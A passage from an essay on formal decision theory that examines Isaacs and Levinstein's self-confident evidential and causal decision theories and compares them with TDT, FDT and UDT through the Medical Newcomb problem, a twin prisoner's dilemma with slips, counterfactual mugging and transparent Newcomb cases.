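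In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent doesn't press the button because whether she is a psychopath depends on what her decision function returns. Paul instead treats psychopathy as a fixed fact and his utilities as evidence about it. The theories can therefore recommend different acts. If Paul knew his utilities, still thought he was not a psychopath, and would change his mind only if he found himself pressing the button, then self-confident and standard CDT would both recommend pressing. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the story leaves such details open and that their version is only one of many.

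### The Medical Newcomb Problem

The second case plays the same role for EDT as the button case does for CDT. Susan would like to smoke. She believes that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because some medical condition tends to cause both. Someone offers her a Camel. She knows that she would enjoy any cigarette but isn't sure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is confident that people who prefer one of these brands are especially likely to have the condition, but can't tell which brand she associates with it. In fact, she prefers Camels and believes that people who prefer them are more likely to have the condition.

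Accepting the Camel is evidence that she prefers Camels, and therefore that she has the condition. Under standard EDT, she should refuse. But she has trouble working this out, because it depends on credences she can't identify.

Conditional on her actual decision situation, Susan prefers Camels with probability 1. Accepting one therefore gives her no further evidence about her preference or her health, so a follower of self-confident EDT smokes. Susan can work this out too, because her preference is settled once she supposes her decision situation fixed, whichever brand she prefers and whatever risk she associates with it.

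Self-confident decision theory resembles the tickle defence of EDT and the step in timeless decision theory (TDT) in which the agent conditions on what she knows about the initial state of her own computation. Both depend on what she can find out about herself. Self-confidence has the same effect without introspection, so it helps answer the objection that people often can't identify their own motives.

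Like the tickle defence, it works only if the common cause operates through the agent's credences, utilities or options. If the condition sometimes made Susan's hand reach for a cigarette regardless of what she believed or wanted, smoking would still be evidence of the condition, and self-confident EDT could imply that she shouldn't smoke.

Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the self-confident theories are not open to counterexamples in the way the standard ones are. That conclusion is too strong if it covers every known counterexample. Self-confidence makes no difference when an agent is certain of her decision situation, and some of the best counterexamples don't require her to be unsure of it. Even with perfect self-knowledge, an evidential theorist still pays in XOR blackmail, and a causal theorist still refuses to buy the random coin in Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus.

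### Twins who sometimes slip

A draft of Isaacs and Levinstein's paper cites neither TDT nor FDT. Levinstein had written about FDT with Soares in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) mentions FDT as a theory that agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem, but doesn't compare it with self-confidence. The comparison and example below are not Isaacs and Levinstein's.

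Suppose Aomame and her twin share a procedure that favours either cooperating or defecting. Each of them does what it favours 90 per cent of the time, and their slips are independent. With the usual payoffs, Aomame's expected winnings in dollars are:

| | Aomame cooperates | Aomame defects |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure favours cooperating | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| The procedure favours defecting | 0.5 | 1.9 |

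Aomame thinks the procedure is equally likely to favour cooperating or defecting. If it favours cooperating, her twin cooperates with probability 0.9, so defecting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1.

If she follows EDT, she treats her own act as evidence of what the procedure favours. If she cooperates, it probably favours cooperating, and if she defects, it probably favours defecting:

Cooperate: 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.1

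Defect: 0.1 × 9.1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.62

She cooperates. If she follows CDT, she gives each row a weight of one half whatever she does, so she compares 2.5 for cooperating with 5.5 for defecting, and defects.

Self-confident EDT's recommendation depends on why Aomame is unsure what the procedure favours. Suppose the procedure favours cooperating if the twins are more than 50 per cent confident in a certain argument for cooperation, and otherwise favours defecting. Aomame knows that she and her twin have the same credence in the argument, but she can't tell how high it is. The two rows then represent different decision situations. Conditional on the situation she is actually in, she is certain which row applies, and her own act gives her no further evidence about her twin. She therefore compares either 4.5 with 9.1 or 0.5 with 1.9. Defecting is better in both cases, and she can work this out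 without knowing which row she is in, so she defects.

By the standards of ordinary EDT, becoming self-confident has made her worse off, because she expects 4.1 from cooperating and 2.62 from defecting. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this kind of case. Isaacs and Levinstein could reply that she only seemed to have a reason to cooperate because she didn't know her own credence. If she had known it, ordinary EDT would also have recommended defecting. A moral theory based on self-confident EDT would face the same problem with voters who are alike in this way, whereas generalised act consequentialism uses FDT and can still link their decisions.

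If Aomame follows FDT, she keeps her credence in the argument fixed and asks what would happen if her procedure returned a different act for that same input. Whichever act it returned, her twin would choose that act 90 per cent of the time. Assuming that she does what the procedure favours, her expected payoff is 4.5 if it returns "cooperate" and 1.9 if it returns "defect", so she cooperates. If she allows for her own slips as well, the expected payoffs are 4.96 and 1.76, and she still cooperates.

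Both EDT and FDT lead her to compare outcomes in different rows. Under EDT, she becomes more confident of one row or the other as she considers each act, whereas under FDT she keeps her beliefs fixed and supposes a counterlogical. So conditioning on her actual decision situation removes the evidential theorist's reason for cooperating but not the functional theorist's.

It also shows how much the functional theorist's case for cooperation depends on the counterlogical. Once Aomame's decision situation is fixed, nothing in her conditional credences connects her act with her twin's. To cooperate for the functional theorist's reason, she needs a defensible account of what would be true if the procedure returned something that it doesn't. Spohn and his colleagues avoid needing such an account by keeping the procedure fixed and varying the states of mind that it takes as input. But a self-confident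 agent holds those states fixed, so she can't use their argument for cooperating either.

### When the output remains uncertain

Aomame might be certain of her decision situation (her credences, utilities and options) and still be unable to work out what the procedure favours. The two rows then represent two possible outputs of the procedure for the same decision situation.

Conditioning on that situation no longer tells her which row applies. If she still considers both equally likely, self-confident EDT gives the same figures as ordinary EDT, 4.1 and 2.62, and she cooperates. More generally, let h be her credence, given her decision situation, that the procedure favours cooperating. Her options are then worth:

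Cooperate: (0.05 + 4h)/(0.1 + 0.8h)

Defect: (1.71 − 0.8h)/(0.9 − 0.8h)

Aomame cooperates if h is between about 0.06 and 0.83. Outside that range, she defects because she is so sure what the procedure favours that her own act would barely change her mind. A functional theorist cooperates whatever h is. Under self-confident EDT, therefore, Aomame may cooperate only because she can't predict the result of her own reasoning, and she has less reason to cooperate as she gets better at predicting it.

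Isaacs and Levinstein's formal definition of a decision situation includes credences, utilities and options, but not the function that turns them into an act. Elsewhere, they say that a self-confident agent should also bet at any odds that her decision function is what it is. Adding the function to the definition would create a problem for self-confident EDT. In the standard framework, an agent is certain of every logical truth, so once she conditions on both her decision situation and her decision function, she is certain which act the function returns. If she always performs the act it returns, every other act has probability 0 and an evidential theorist no longer counts it as an option, so the only option left is the act she was already going to perform.

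### Two ways of departing from what the agent knows

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should also choose by probabilities other than her present credences, but these probabilities leave out some of what she knows. In counterfactual mugging, she knows that the coin landed tails, and UDT requires her to set this knowledge aside and pay. A self-confident agent keeps everything she has learned and also acts on facts about herself that she hasn't learned.

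Self-confidence therefore doesn't help justify paying in counterfactual mugging or leaving the thousand dollars in the transparent boxes. The woman who sees tails is still certain, conditional on her actual decision situation, that the coin landed tails, so she refuses to pay under both self-confident theories.

Anti-Futility even seems to count against FDT in such cases. Suppose a woman looks at two full boxes and could not have her present credences unless the boxes were full. Her decision situation then guarantees that she will get $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. Taking one is worse in every world that fits her situation, so Anti-Futility forbids it. A functional theorist will answer that if the woman's procedure led her to take both, she would probably never have been in this situation. The theorist therefore has to reject Anti-Futility where a predictor is involved,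 but can still accept it for Jane's bets, since the way Jane bets doesn't affect her credence in rain.

### Could FDT be self-confident?

One could try to make FDT self-confident by conditioning Greene and Levinstein's formula on the agent's actual decision situation:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(MyAlg(input) = a □→ s | D = d) × u(a, s)

This keeps the link between the twins. Aomame holds her credences and utilities fixed, supposes a different output and cooperates. But an agent's actual credences reflect what she has seen, so conditioning on them usually means conditioning on her observations as well, which FDT was meant to avoid. In front of the transparent boxes, she would condition on having the credences of someone who has just seen a million dollars, and she would take both boxes.

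The result is closer to TDT than to FDT. In a self-confident version of TDT, the agent would condition on the actual initial state of her computation, including the parts she doesn't know. She would cooperate with her twin, decline the bet that can't pay off and, like other TDT agents, refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

One could instead keep FDT's verdict on the transparent boxes by treating the decision situation as Yudkowsky and Soares treat an observation, as an input to the function rather than something to condition on. The agent would choose the best policy for all the decision situations she might be in and then perform the act it assigns to her actual one. Meacham's cohesive theory has this structure, since its strategies assign an act to every combination of credences, utilities and options. If Jane gives the four possibilities equal weight, her best policy is to buy the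 second bet when her credence in rain is high and the first when it is low, as she would under the self-confident formula. She doesn't have to know which entry in the policy applies to her, as long as her actual credences determine her act.

But she needs one set of probabilities for comparing policies, and her credences differ from one decision situation to another. If she uses her actual credences, she may choose a different policy in each situation. If she uses the credences she would have had before any evidence, she has to say what those are, which is the difficulty Meacham's theory already faces. A functional theorist's choice also depends on a graph of which things vary with her decision function, and self-confidence can't supply that graph or correct it if it's wrong. Even if she knows her own mind perfectly and acts on exactly the beliefs and wants she has, she could still be wrong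 about whether her twin would choose as she does.
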